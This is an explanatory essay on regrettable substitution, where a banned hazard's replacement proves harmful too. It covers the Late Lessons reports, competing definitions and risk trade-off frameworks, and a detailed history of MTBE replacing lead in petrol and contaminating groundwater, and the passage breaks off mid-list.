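# Regrettable substitution: when the replacement for a banned hazard brings a new one

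## How hazards are banned and replaced, and the Late Lessons reports

Regrettable substitution is the replacement of a hazardous substance or practice by another that turns out to be hazardous too. For much of the twentieth century, for example, manufacturers put asbestos, a fibrous mineral, into boiler insulation, housing and consumer goods, and people who breathed its dust developed lung disease and cancer, often decades later. When the scale of the illness forced a change, manufacturers turned first to other fibrous minerals, which shared some of the properties that made asbestos dangerous, such as fibre size. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), the closing analysis in a collection of histories of badly handled hazards, reports that these minerals proved harmful in much the same way, though they were much less harmful than asbestos.

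### Hazard, exposure and risk

Arguments over such cases depend on the difference between hazard, exposure and risk. A hazard is the capacity of a substance, practice or system to cause harm. Exposure is how much, how often and by what route people or nature come into contact with it. Risk is the chance and size of the harm, given the hazard and the exposure.

Tetraethyl lead shows why the distinction between hazard and risk matters. From the 1920s refiners added this compound to petrol to stop engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel in the cylinder. About a dozen workers died making it, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on its safety. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) describes the debate; Herbert Needleman was one of the scientists who later measured lead's effects on children. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless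 workers and said the public was at no risk, because exposure in the street was nothing like exposure in the factory. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, answered that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Neither side denied that the compound could poison people, but they disagreed about exposure, and therefore about risk.

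A persistent substance remains in the environment long after its release. Lead from car exhausts will stay in soils for centuries, so people will still be exposed to it after sales of leaded petrol end. Persistence is useful to regulators because chemists can often detect it before anyone has found a harmful effect. The European Environment Agency points out that enough was known from the start about the persistence of PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals), CFC refrigerants and MTBE, the additive that followed lead in petrol, to serve as a warning in each case.

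The last term is function, the job that a substance or practice does. The function of tetraethyl lead was to prevent engine knock. Other methods, such as blending alcohol into the fuel, could also prevent it.

### Bans, phase-outs and mandates

A ban forbids a use outright. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol after the workers' deaths. A phase-out lowers the permitted amount in steps to zero, which gives producers time to adapt. Germany cut the lead allowed in a litre of petrol from the usual 0.6 grams to 0.4 grams in 1972 and 0.15 grams in 1976.

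A mandate requires people to adopt something. Some mandates set only the result. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut emissions, and General Motors chose to fit catalytic converters. Other mandates partly specify the means. In 1990 Congress required refiners to add oxygen-bearing compounds to petrol in polluted areas, and the use of MTBE, one such compound, rose steeply (Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës, 2001, *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*). The more closely a mandate specifies the means, the more responsibility the legislator bears for a bad substitute.

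A ban on a useful substance nearly always leads to a substitute, because people still need what the substance did. Without lead in petrol, engines still knock and drivers still want to drive. If the law doesn't specify a replacement, producers choose one, and they have good reason to prefer a drop-in replacement, which works with the equipment they already own. The substitute need not be another chemical. A redesigned engine can do the job of an anti-knock additive, and sometimes people can do without.

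Governments took lead out of petrol because even small amounts in the blood damage children's brains and because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. Germany began to limit it in 1972 and the United States in 1973, and the American phase-out was complete in 1995. A 1985 European directive required every member state to offer unleaded petrol by October 1989, and the European phase-out under the Aarhus Protocol, an international agreement, ran from 1998 to 2005. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

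### The two Late Lessons reports

Much of the evidence on these histories comes from two collections published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with information. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), covers fourteen cases, from radiation and asbestos to overfishing and "mad cow disease". David Gee of the agency started the project, and Poul Harremoës, a Danish environmental engineer, chaired the editors. Specialists wrote the chapters, and many of them had taken part in the events they described. For example, Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole.

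The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the 2001 volume lists four questions that the editors put to every author. When did the first credible scientific warning of harm appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about it, and when? What were the costs and benefits of the action or inaction, for which groups and over what period? What lessons follow for future decisions? Authors found the third question the hardest, partly because most of them were not economists and partly because there is no credible way to reduce such different gains and losses to one figure. Anyone choosing between a substitute that pollutes water and one that pollutes air faces the same difficulty.

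None of the four questions is about replacement itself, so the collection covers substitutes only where a case history happens to include one. The choice of cases limits its coverage further, because all fourteen are what the editors call false negatives, in which governments treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. The editors also looked for false positives, in which a government acts against a danger that proves unreal. They invited industry representatives to propose some, but found no suitable example. A regrettable substitution does not fit either label well, because the original warning can be right and the action justified while the replacement causes harm.

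A second volume followed in 2013. Its editors, again including Gee, gave contributors seven questions to structure their chapters and added cases such as lead in petrol, mercury, DDT and nanotechnology. They also commissioned an analysis of false positives, and the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) reports that these are rare compared with false negatives. That may well be true of the record the editors examined, but histories of ignored warnings cannot show how often substitutions succeed, because they seldom include the successful ones.

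The *Conclusions* of the European Environment Agency's first Late Lessons volume (2001) start from the need to balance restricting innovation too much against permitting too much. They find that governments often ignored clear warnings, but also that regulators sometimes acted without enough thought for alternatives or for how a measure would work in practice. They add that over-precaution can be expensive too. They endorse the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should reduce serious potential hazards before they have strong proof of harm, taking into account the likely costs and benefits of acting and of waiting.

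### The twelve lessons

In shortened form, the editors' advice to governments is:

1. Respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.
2. Monitor health and the environment over the long term, and research early warnings.
3. Look for blind spots and gaps in the science.
4. Reduce the obstacles to learning between disciplines.
5. Take account of real-world conditions.
6. Scrutinise the claimed benefits along with the risks.
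7. Evaluate a range of alternatives, and favour robust, diverse and adaptable technologies.
8. Use lay and local knowledge as well as expertise.
9. Consider the assumptions and values of different social groups.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties.
11. Reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action.
12. Avoid "paralysis by analysis": act when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

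In the first item, "risk" has a narrower, technical meaning and covers only cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Under ignorance, some of the outcomes are unknown, as with CFCs before 1974, when nobody had suggested that they could damage the ozone layer. A new substitute is usually closer to a case of ignorance than the hazard it replaces, whose faults have had decades to appear.

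Real-world conditions (lesson 5) matter because safety assessments assume proper use, and actual use is messier. Regulators assumed that PCBs would stay inside closed equipment, but poorly maintained machines leaked them, accidents poisoned people, and some owners disposed of them illegally. The US assessment of MTBE underestimated the leaks from storage tanks at petrol stations. The European Environment Agency notes that hospitals can differ by a factor of 100 in the radiation dose they give for the same X-ray examination. Scale also changes conditions. After the 1925 conference, a committee spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds to prohibit leaded petrol, but warned that wider use might create very different conditions. The committee urged further research, but the Public Health Service never carried it out, and for the next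 forty years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all the studies. The committee's warning is especially relevant to substitutes for common products, which can go from small trials to near-universal use in a few years.

Scrutinizing a product's benefits (lesson 6) can show that it has no real function, in which case a ban leaves nothing to replace. Doctors gave DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Data from trials in 1953 showed that it did not work in certain groups of mothers and caused harm. Marketing continued, and bans came only 20 to 30 years later, after researchers found a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. In other cases the benefit is real but narrower than it looks. Taller chimneys relieved the smoke and sulphur that were making city dwellers ill in the 1950s, but this success may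 have distracted attention from the acid gases they sent over long distances, which damaged the environment elsewhere.

The advice to evaluate a range of alternatives (lesson 7) bears most directly on substitution. In October 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind tetraethyl lead, drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol. He praised the blend to fellow engineers, though he thought it costly. By April 1925, when money had been invested in lead, he and his superior Charles Kettering were telling the press that no other material would work. The Surgeon General had planned for the conference that May to last several days and consider alternatives, but it ended in under seven hours without considering them. Needleman and Gee report that a committee member later recommended continuing to look for alternatives, but that this recommendation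 was left out of the final text.

The editors want the comparison made early because institutions and markets grow around whichever technology wins, even a markedly inferior one, and make it costly to replace. They also favour keeping several technologies in use, so that an unexpected harm from one does less damage. The baseline matters too. The European Environment Agency suggests that regulators were perhaps too tolerant of the first replacements for CFCs because these looked good compared with CFCs, while nobody properly examined more benign options.

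Most of the other lessons amount to advice to know more, which could delay action, so lesson 12 warns against paralysis by analysis. The editors' model of timely action is John Snow, a London doctor who found in September 1854 that virtually all of the 83 people who had died in a local cholera outbreak had drunk from the Broad Street pump. He recommended removing the pump handle, and the authorities did so the next day, although most scientists rejected his theory and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium responsible until 1884. Had Snow been wrong, removing the handle would only have angered some residents. The editors' opposite example is American benzene regulation, where a Supreme Court decision required regulators to gather many layers of evidence before they could act. They quote with approval a British committee on antibiotics in farming, which wrote in 1969 that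 "the cry for more research should not be allowed to hold up our recommendations".

### Comparing alternatives and acting in time

The need to evaluate alternatives can conflict with the need to act promptly. If a government compares every option before it restricts a hazard, people remain exposed in the meantime, and the hazard's makers gain from each extra round of study. But acting on the first reasonable concern may push a whole industry towards something that nobody has examined. Governments may also wait for a better option that no one is developing. Needleman recalled a DuPont representative telling him over dinner, after a good deal of wine, that the company would not spend 100 million dollars on a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. This is only one man's recollection, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

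In general, the editors argue that how much proof a government needs before it acts should depend on the size of the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the consequences of being wrong in either direction, and the alternatives available. On this view, comparing substitutes helps a government decide how soon to act. Snow's case fits this view well, but it was unusually easy because the neighbourhood already had cleaner piped water, and few regulators start with a proven replacement.

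Some kinds of research also delay action more than others. When researchers in the Great Lakes region looked for the cause of a collapse in bird populations, each new discipline added possible causes and weakened the case against any one chemical. The European Environment Agency contrasts this with research that starts from a known chemical and looks for its effects, where a broader search turns up more reasons for caution. Comparing substitutes is research of the second kind, and although it can delay a decision, it does not weaken the evidence against the original hazard.

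A staged reduction eases the conflict further by lowering exposure while the comparison goes on. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. But the extra time may go unused. Commercial production of MTBE in the United States began in 1979, six years after the first federal rule on lead, yet regulators appear to have given other ways of preventing engine knock little formal scrutiny. With six years available, haste is a poor explanation for that omission.

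## What makes a substitution regrettable

The mineral fibres that replaced asbestos harmed people in much the same way, but far less. Whether that was a regrettable substitution depends on the definition, and writers on chemical safety use at least four.

### Competing definitions

The strictest definition requires the substitute to be at least as harmful as the thing it replaced. *Towards a paradigm shift in environmental health decision-making*, a case study of the sunscreen ingredient oxybenzone, warns against introducing an "equally or more harmful chemical". By this standard the replacements for asbestos were not regrettable. Applying the standard means measuring both harms, which people rarely do. The same paper gives a series of insecticides as an example. American growers sprayed orchards with lead arsenate, then switched to DDT, then to organophosphates and later to neonicotinoids,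 three of which the EU now severely restricts. Each proved harmful, but that does not show that any was as harmful as the one before.

Another definition, from the Swedish Chemicals Agency's guide for companies, *Substitution of hazardous substances*, is that regrettable substitution means swapping a substance for another "with similar properties". The asbestos replacements fit this definition, but taken literally it also covers some successful substitutions. Detergent makers once relied on branched alkylbenzene sulfonates, cleaning agents that break down poorly in the environment. In 1964 they introduced the linear form, a nearly identical molecule that bacteria digest readily. Sweetman (2020), in *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry*, calls this an excellent example of a small structural change that greatly reduced a chemical's impact. The similarity that matters is therefore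 in the hazardous properties.

Even that version misses substitutes that cause a different kind of harm from the one that prompted the change. In the late 1990s, firms increasingly used the solvent 1-bromopropane as a drop-in replacement for methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, which were known or suspected to cause cancer. Within months, there were reports of workers with severe nerve damage (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2016, *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks*).

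*Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any alternative that "later proves equally harmful or introduces new risks". This includes too much, because nearly every substitute introduces some new risk. A water-based cleaner that made factory floors slippery would count as regrettable, even if it replaced a solvent that was killing people.

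The remaining definition concerns what people knew when they made the change. The Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle* applies the term to replacing a known hazard with a substance whose hazards are not yet known. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 article on safety regulation, relayed the observation that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer and that researchers had studied them less. If missing data is enough, the switch from EDB was regrettable immediately, whatever later tests found. Under the other definitions, nobody could have called it regrettable until the results came in.

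*Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (Chirsir, Palm and colleagues, 2024) counts a structurally similar replacement as regrettable if it is also hazardous, may be more hazardous, or has not been tested broadly enough. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* (2023) instead requires both that the replacement was never assessed for toxicity and that it later proved toxic. That wording would exclude a substitute that passed its tests and later injured people, which seems odd.

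It is also unclear how much evidence is needed to show that a substitute is harmful. The Commission discusses DINCH, which manufacturers use in place of phthalates to soften plastic in food packaging, toys and medical devices. In laboratory tests, the compounds the body makes from DINCH activated human hormone receptors. These results are a reason to investigate further, but they are far from showing that DINCH has made anyone ill.

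### Where the term came from

The worry behind regrettable substitution is much older than the phrase. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) notes that people have warned for at least two thousand years that a cure can be worse than the disease ("iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical care). *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, credits the economist Lester Lave with the first explanation of "risk-risk" analysis, in 1981. In 1985 Whipple complained that governments ban things as too risky and people then choose alternatives that are often more hazardous. He admitted that no one knew how common this was, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, worked without any conspicuous shift of risk. A bill before the US Congress in February 1995 would have required agencies to report "significant substitution risks" to human health.

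Chirsir and colleagues report that "regrettable substitution" first appeared in the literature in 2011, though the phrase may well be older in speech or in trade publications. By 2013 campaigners were using it. In *Making regrettable substitution a thing of the past*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, Harvey warned companies against "exchanging a problem for a problem". She contrasted this with "informed substitution", in which a company compares the possible replacements before choosing one.

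Writers on risk trade-offs had often been sceptical of regulation, but the people who took up the term "regrettable substitution" mostly wanted more of it. *Project TENDR* (2016), a consensus statement on chemicals that may damage the developing brain, used the term to describe manufacturers replacing a banned chemical with similar ones that may raise the same concerns or that hardly anyone has tested. Campaigners of this kind saw bad substitutes as a reason to regulate more chemicals, and sooner.

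### Worse than what?

Most of these definitions leave the basis of comparison vague. Let H(x) stand for the total harm from using option x to do a particular job, and let h with a subscript k stand for harm of one kind, such as cancer or water pollution. Call the banned hazard B, the substitute S, and the best other option available at the time A, which might be another chemical, a redesign or doing without. A substitution can then disappoint in three ways:

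- **Worse than the banned hazard:** H(S) > H(B).
- **Better than the banned hazard, but worse than another available option:** H(A) < H(S) < H(B).
- **Better overall, but with a new kind of harm:** H(S) < H(B), although hₖ(S) > hₖ(B) = 0 for some kind of harm k.

A substitute can be an improvement on the hazard it replaced and still be regrettable. Critics of MTBE, for instance, can accept that it was better than lead in petrol and still fault the decision to use it, because there were other ways to prevent engine knock.

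Suppose factories clean metal parts with a solvent that causes cancer. After a ban, they switch to a similar solvent, though they could have washed the parts with hot water and detergent. The figures below are invented and represent harm per year, in units that allow different kinds of injury and damage to be added together.

| Kind of harm (invented figures) | Banned solvent (B) | Substitute solvent (S) | Hot water and detergent (A) |
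|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Nerve damage | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Water pollution | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **35** |

The substitute is better than the banned solvent because it cuts the total from 100 to 60, but it is worse than washing, which could have cut the total to 35. The substitute also injures workers' nerves, which the old solvent never did.

The verdict also depends on how heavily each harm is weighted. If nerve damage counts w times as much as it does in the table, the substitute's total becomes 30 + 30w, which exceeds the original solvent's total of 100 when w is greater than 7/3, or about 2.3. People who agree on the medical facts can therefore disagree about whether the change did more harm than good.

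The comparison with another option depends on which options count as available. Wiener illustrates this with a curve he had drawn earlier with John Graham, a risk analyst. One axis shows protection against the original risk, the other shows protection against the side effect, and the curve marks the best combinations that current methods allow. In his example, airbags, American regulators reported in 1997 that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults, which is a move along the curve. A "smart" airbag that did better on both would push the curve outwards, which Wiener calls "risk-superior". Nobody could fault a car maker for not fitting a device that did not exist. But if a few years of development would have produced one, a critic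 could reasonably say that the industry chose badly or that the law gave it too little time.

The totals should also include any unexpected benefits of the change. Rascoff and Revesz object that analysts of risk trade-offs look for a measure's harmful side effects and ignore its helpful ones. For example, tighter American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Likewise, if a new solvent also lowers the risk of fire, that benefit should be counted.

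### Who bears the new risk

A single total does not show who suffers the harm. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, a collection of case studies, separate the target risk, which a measure is mainly intended to reduce, from the countervailing risk, which the measure creates or increases. They sort risk trade-offs by whether the two risks are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people.

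| | Same kind of risk | Different kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: a cancer-causing sweetener gives way to another suspected of causing cancer | Risk substitution: a chemical protects children's pyjamas from fire but raises the children's risk of cancer |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: airbags save adults in crashes but kill some children | Risk transformation: cleaning up a waste site lowers the neighbours' cancer risk but injures the workers |

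The examples come from Rascoff and Revesz and from Wiener, and some could be classified differently. In the sweetener case, a ban on cyclamates led consumers to switch to saccharin, which Rascoff and Revesz describe as another proven cause of cancer, though scientists have since come to doubt that it causes cancer in people. Wiener says that he does not vouch for every case on his own list of trade-offs and that some of the claims are no doubt exaggerated.

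The grid's term "risk substitution" can be confusing because it covers only a new kind of harm to the same people, while replacing one product with another can lead to any of the four outcomes. The switch to 1-bromopropane was a risk substitution because the same workers who had faced a possible cancer risk now faced nerve damage. If the new solvent had spared those workers but polluted a town's drinking water, the switch would have been a risk transformation.

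Rascoff and Revesz sort the cases by cause instead. A measure may create a risk directly, as the flame-retardant pyjamas did, or push people towards another product, as the cyclamate ban did. It may also lull people into taking less care, or cost so much that people become poorer and their health suffers. Regrettable substitution in the usual sense is the second kind. Their scheme is more useful for tracing how a harm arose, but Graham and Wiener's is better for explaining why officials missed it. An agency that deals only with cancer is badly placed to notice nerve damage, and one that protects residents may overlook workers.

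The grid also raises a question of fairness. In the passenger-side airbag figures, about five lives were saved for every child killed, so the total improved, but some of those children would have survived without the airbag. A substitution that shifts harm onto previously safe people may need a stronger justification than one that reduces everyone's risk, even when the totals are the same. The inequalities can account for this only if they give extra weight to harm to newly exposed people.

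### Who could have known

In the solvent example, suppose nobody had tested the substitute for nerve damage. Its known total would have been 30, below the 35 for washing, so a careful regulator would have recommended it. The mistake would have come to light only when workers fell ill.

Dosunmu and colleagues describe how a company under pressure to remove a hormone-disrupting chemical, for example, may test the replacement only for effects on hormones and so miss some other danger. European law adds to the problem because it requires less testing for substances sold in smaller quantities, and one sold in amounts of one to ten tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity. When the old chemical has a long record of harm, people can easily mistake this lack of data for a lack of danger.

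The European Environment Agency's 2001 report distinguishes two reasons why decision-makers may not know about a harm. Under "institutional ignorance", the relevant information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people making the decision. Under "societal ignorance", nobody has it. The agency gives MTBE as an example of institutional ignorance. Experts on engines, combustion and air pollution dominated the decision to use it, and they essentially disregarded the available information about its persistence and its strong taste and smell in water. The standard example of societal ignorance is CFCs before anyone suspected their effect on the ozone layer.

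Better communication between specialists can cure institutional ignorance, and it is relatively cheap. Societal ignorance requires research, the variety of technologies that the editors recommend, and some readiness to change course. The ignorance surrounding a substance can also change from societal to institutional. Scientists published the mechanism of ozone depletion in *Nature* in 1974, but regulators largely neglected it until measurements confirmed the damage.

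One argument against calling a substitution regrettable when nobody could have foreseen the harm is that the word sounds like criticism. It suggests that somebody should have chosen differently, which is unfair if no reasonable check would have revealed the problem. *Being Concerned with Substances of Concern* (2026), an article on the ethics of product design, points out that even well-meaning designers cannot predict every consequence of choosing a material. If any harm discovered later is enough, any substitution could come to be called regrettable, and a company that replaced a proven poison after careful testing would be judged the same as one that did no testing. The case also wouldn't teach anyone to compare alternatives more carefully, since a more careful comparison would have had the same result.

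One argument for counting unforeseeable harm is that the people who suffer it are no less ill because nobody predicted the cause. Another is that leaving out the blameless cases makes it hard to find out how often substitutions go wrong. Wiener cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that medical care had injured 3.7 per cent of patients. Of those injuries, 72.3 per cent did not result from doctors' errors. A hospital that counted only the injuries it could blame on a doctor would miss nearly three-quarters of the total, including many that it could prevent by sharing records better. Wiener thinks that the side effects of regulation are similar and come mostly from how institutions are organised, though the hospital figures cannot prove this.

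The stronger case is for counting the harm even if no one could have foreseen it, and then asking separately whether anyone could have. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) worked in roughly this order in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*. They collected cases commonly described as trading one risk for another, and asked why regulators had acted, why the new risk arose and how they could have avoided it. If they could not have avoided it by any means available then, the case still belongs in the record, but the right response may be to monitor new products more closely rather than to blame whoever chose this one.

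A drawback of this approach is that the verdict on a substitution can change long after the event, so any list of successes is provisional. In *Types of risk transformation*, a case study of flame retardants, Busby, Alcock and MacGillivray (2012) argue that risks tend to change form rather than disappear, both because the world changes and because people come to understand it differently.

Foreseeability is also a matter of degree, because people can sometimes foresee how serious an unexpected harm would be without knowing what it will be. The European Environment Agency lists three warning signs for CFCs, PCBs and MTBE. They were known to be persistent, they were new artificial substances, and they would readily spread through the environment. Even without knowing about the ozone layer, people could have worked out that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away.

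## MTBE, the additive that followed lead in petrol

MTBE (methyl tert-butyl ether) is a liquid made from methanol and isobutylene, a by-product of oil refining. From 1979 American refiners added it to unleaded petrol to prevent engine knock, as lead had done. About a decade later they began adding much more of it to supply oxygen, which helps petrol burn completely and reduces some exhaust pollution. By 2000 less than 5 per cent of MTBE production was going into petrol to prevent knock, according to *MTBE* (2004), a history of the additive by the law professor McGarity. The familiar account, in which removing lead led to polluted wells, omits the main reason refiners used MTBE, which was to add oxygen.

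### Replacing lead

Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US regulator, to find that refiners would not switch to another additive with equally dangerous emissions before it could ban one on health grounds. In the early 1970s, EPA expected refiners to prevent knock without lead by raising the share of aromatics, a group of petrol ingredients that includes the carcinogen benzene, from 22 to 29 per cent, and it judged the extra fumes less dangerous than lead. But the law covered only emissions, and McGarity found no sign in the published rules that EPA or the refiners had thought about soil or groundwater.

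EPA had also assessed aromatics as a substitute for lead, but many refiners did not want to make more of them. Doing so meant running refineries at higher temperatures and pressures, which cost more and used more energy when oil was scarce. About half of all unleaded petrol contained MMT, a manganese compound, until EPA stopped its use in September 1978 because it interfered with catalytic converters. For refiners that had replaced lead with MMT, MTBE was the second replacement.

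European companies had been producing MTBE commercially since 1973. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës note that it was cheap, that refineries could make it on site, and that it mixed well with petrol and could travel through existing pipelines. It also cost less than adapting a refinery to make more aromatics.

A 1977 law required companies to show EPA that a new additive would not damage cars' emission controls before they could sell it. EPA rejected one application for MTBE in December 1978 for lack of data. In February 1979 it approved another, from the oil company ARCO, for petrol containing up to 7 per cent MTBE. The law obliged EPA to approve any additive that passed this test, and the agency did not consider groundwater. ARCO began production in December 1979, and by 1984 American refiners were using about 620,000 tonnes a year.

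### Adding oxygen

In the late 1980s many officials in California wanted to reduce smog by replacing ordinary petrol with a fuel made mostly of methanol. ARCO, which feared losing its market, developed a less polluting petrol containing MTBE and put it on sale in August 1989. In March 1990 the trade magazine *Chemical Week* called MTBE "the fastest-growing chemical in the world", and Shell launched its own version of the petrol the following month.

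Later in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require refiners to sell "reformulated" petrol, containing at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight, in the cities with the worst ozone pollution. A separate programme required added oxygen in winter petrol in places with too much carbon monoxide. Farm-state senators hoped that the oxygen requirement would create a market for ethanol, which American producers make mainly from maize. The oil industry lobbied successfully against any rule that named a particular fuel. Refiners could therefore choose among ethanol, MTBE and several related compounds, and most chose MTBE.

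Refiners had added 3 to 7 per cent MTBE to petrol when they wanted only to prevent knock. To meet the 2 per cent oxygen requirement, those using MTBE needed about 11 per cent, because oxygen makes up about 18 per cent of its weight. By 1995 American companies were producing about 8 million tonnes of MTBE a year, roughly thirteen times the amount that refiners had used in 1984. In 2000 reformulated petrol made up more than 30 per cent of American sales, and about 87 per cent of it contained MTBE.

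It is hard to say how much of this growth the mandate caused. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës attribute the increase to the 1990 amendments. McGarity points out that the oil companies were already competing to sell cleaner petrol, and doubts that wells would have escaped contamination without the law. Both may be right. The companies had chosen MTBE freely, but the mandate made it much harder to stop using, because a refiner that left it out of reformulated petrol now had to find another source of oxygen.

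### How MTBE reaches drinking water

Sunlight breaks MTBE down quickly in the air, but it lasts much longer underground. When petrol leaks from a buried tank, most of its ingredients dissolve poorly in water and tend to cling to the soil, where microbes digest them. MTBE dissolves readily, moves at about the same speed as the groundwater and is harder for microbes to break down. Two field studies in the late 1990s detected no breakdown, and a laboratory study found only very slow breakdown. Other researchers have observed MTBE breaking down in places without oxygen, but it can still travel much further from a leak than benzene does.

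Until the 1960s American petrol stations installed bare steel tanks, which rust and can leak. In December 1986 an EPA official told oil companies that more than 700,000 underground tanks held petroleum products and that about 30 per cent of them leaked.

A small leak can spoil a great deal of water. Pure MTBE dissolves in water up to about 50,000 milligrams per litre. When water touches petrol, the amount that dissolves is roughly proportional to MTBE's share of the fuel, so petrol with 10 per cent MTBE gives

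0.10 × 50,000 = 5,000 mg/l, or 5,000,000 micrograms per litre.

Danish researchers put the concentration at which people can smell MTBE in water at 180 micrograms per litre, while Californian regulators put it as low as 5. Dividing by these thresholds shows how much clean water it takes to hide the smell:

- 5,000,000 ÷ 180 ≈ 28,000
- 5,000,000 ÷ 5 = 1,000,000

One litre of water that has been in contact with the petrol must therefore mix with about 28,000 litres of clean water by the Danish figure, or a million by the Californian one.

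A litre of petrol with 10 per cent MTBE contains about 74 grams of it, enough to bring nearly 15 million litres of water up to the Californian threshold or about 400,000 litres up to the Danish one. These are upper limits, because some of the MTBE evaporates or breaks down and a leak never mixes evenly with the water around it. But the figures make it easier to see how fuel spilled in a single car accident in Standish, Maine, travelled through more than 700 metres of fractured rock and contaminated over 20 household wells.

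### Santa Monica and the bans

In late 1995 the city of Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in one of its drinking-water wells. Concentrations rose, and by June 1996 the city had started to close wells. Investigators identified about ten possible sources within a kilometre. Later they found that a different leaking tank had contaminated the city's other group of wells with MTBE. Santa Monica lost 71 per cent of its local water supply and had to buy about half the water it used, at a cost of 3.5 million dollars a year.

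The US Geological Survey showed in 1996 that the problem extended well beyond one city. It had tested shallow groundwater in eight urban areas for volatile organic compounds, a class that includes most petrol ingredients and many solvents, and MTBE was the second most common one it found. In 1998 EPA appointed a Blue Ribbon Panel of experts to review the use of oxygen-bearing additives. The panel reported in 1999 that 5 to 10 per cent of community water supplies in areas of heavy use contained detectable MTBE. The oil industry countered that only 1.9 per cent of California's public water systems had measurable levels. Both figures may be accurate, since the panel's figure covered only areas of heavy use. Neither figure shows how many supplies contained enough MTBE to taste.

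The panel broadly agreed that refiners should use much less MTBE, and several members wanted them to use none. California's governor had already ordered in March 1999 that it be removed from the state's petrol by the end of 2002. By 2004 sixteen states had passed bans, and New York's took effect that January. In 2005 Congress abolished the oxygen requirement for reformulated petrol.

Regulators elsewhere were also slow to act. Erik Arvin, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, warned the Danish environmental agency in 1990 that MTBE was mobile in groundwater and seemed to persist there. The agency did not see this as a problem, because it considered tank leaks minor and had rarely found petrol ingredients in groundwater. But that experience was with ingredients that tend to stay near the leak, so it was a poor guide to MTBE. The agency set a provisional limit of 30 micrograms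 per litre in 1998.

### What the oxygen was worth

In 1998 researchers at the University of California compared three ways of making reformulated petrol: with MTBE, with ethanol, and with no added oxygen but more toluene or iso-octane, both of which are ordinary petrol ingredients. All three reduced pollution by about the same amount. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës report these estimates for MTBE in California:

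| Item | Low estimate (million dollars a year) | High estimate (million dollars a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit of cleaner air | 14 | 78 |
| Cost of treating contaminated water | 340 | 1,480 |
| Cost to drivers of the oxygenated fuel | 435 | 1,055 |
| Recreational boating given up to protect reservoirs | 160 | 200 |

The three costs total between 935 million and 2,735 million dollars a year. The lowest estimate for water treatment alone is more than four times the highest estimate of the benefit. Petrol without added oxygen was the cheapest way to meet the air-quality goals, followed by petrol with ethanol.

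MTBE's benefits to air quality were small, partly because most of the improvement came from other changes to the fuel, such as reducing benzene. The US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that adding MTBE made no significant difference to emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds. The Blue Ribbon Panel, however, found evidence that added oxygen reduced carbon monoxide. Both could be partly right, because oxygen helps older cars most and the benefit shrank as drivers replaced them.

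The treatment costs are the least certain part of the comparison. The researchers assumed that water companies would use activated carbon to bring MTBE below 5 micrograms per litre. In their 2001 chapter, Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës mention unpublished work suggesting that ordinary sand filters might be enough, which would make MTBE look much less expensive. They treat the estimate as provisional.

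The researchers' baseline was the conventional petrol sold just before reformulated petrol appeared, so their results are evidence about the decision to add oxygen and do not show whether MTBE was a good replacement for lead.

### Who could have known

Researchers reported in 1954 that microbes break down ethers, the chemical family that includes MTBE, very slowly. By 1960 textbooks covered this, along with information about taste and smell. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës argue that competent chemists could therefore have predicted that MTBE would persist in groundwater. But they admit that "documentation for this argument has however not been found", so they have no record of anyone drawing that conclusion at the time. The first published experiments on MTBE itself that pointed to the problem date from 1990.

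European law did little to prompt questions about MTBE's persistence. From 1979 it required companies to submit data on new chemicals before selling them, and persistence counted as a warning sign. But the rules exempted substances already on the market before September 1981, including MTBE, which companies had been selling since the 1970s. The EU adopted rules for evaluating existing chemicals only in 1993, and a draft assessment of MTBE did not appear until the end of 2000.

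McGarity identifies five decisions at which EPA or Congress could have prevented the damage or greatly reduced it:

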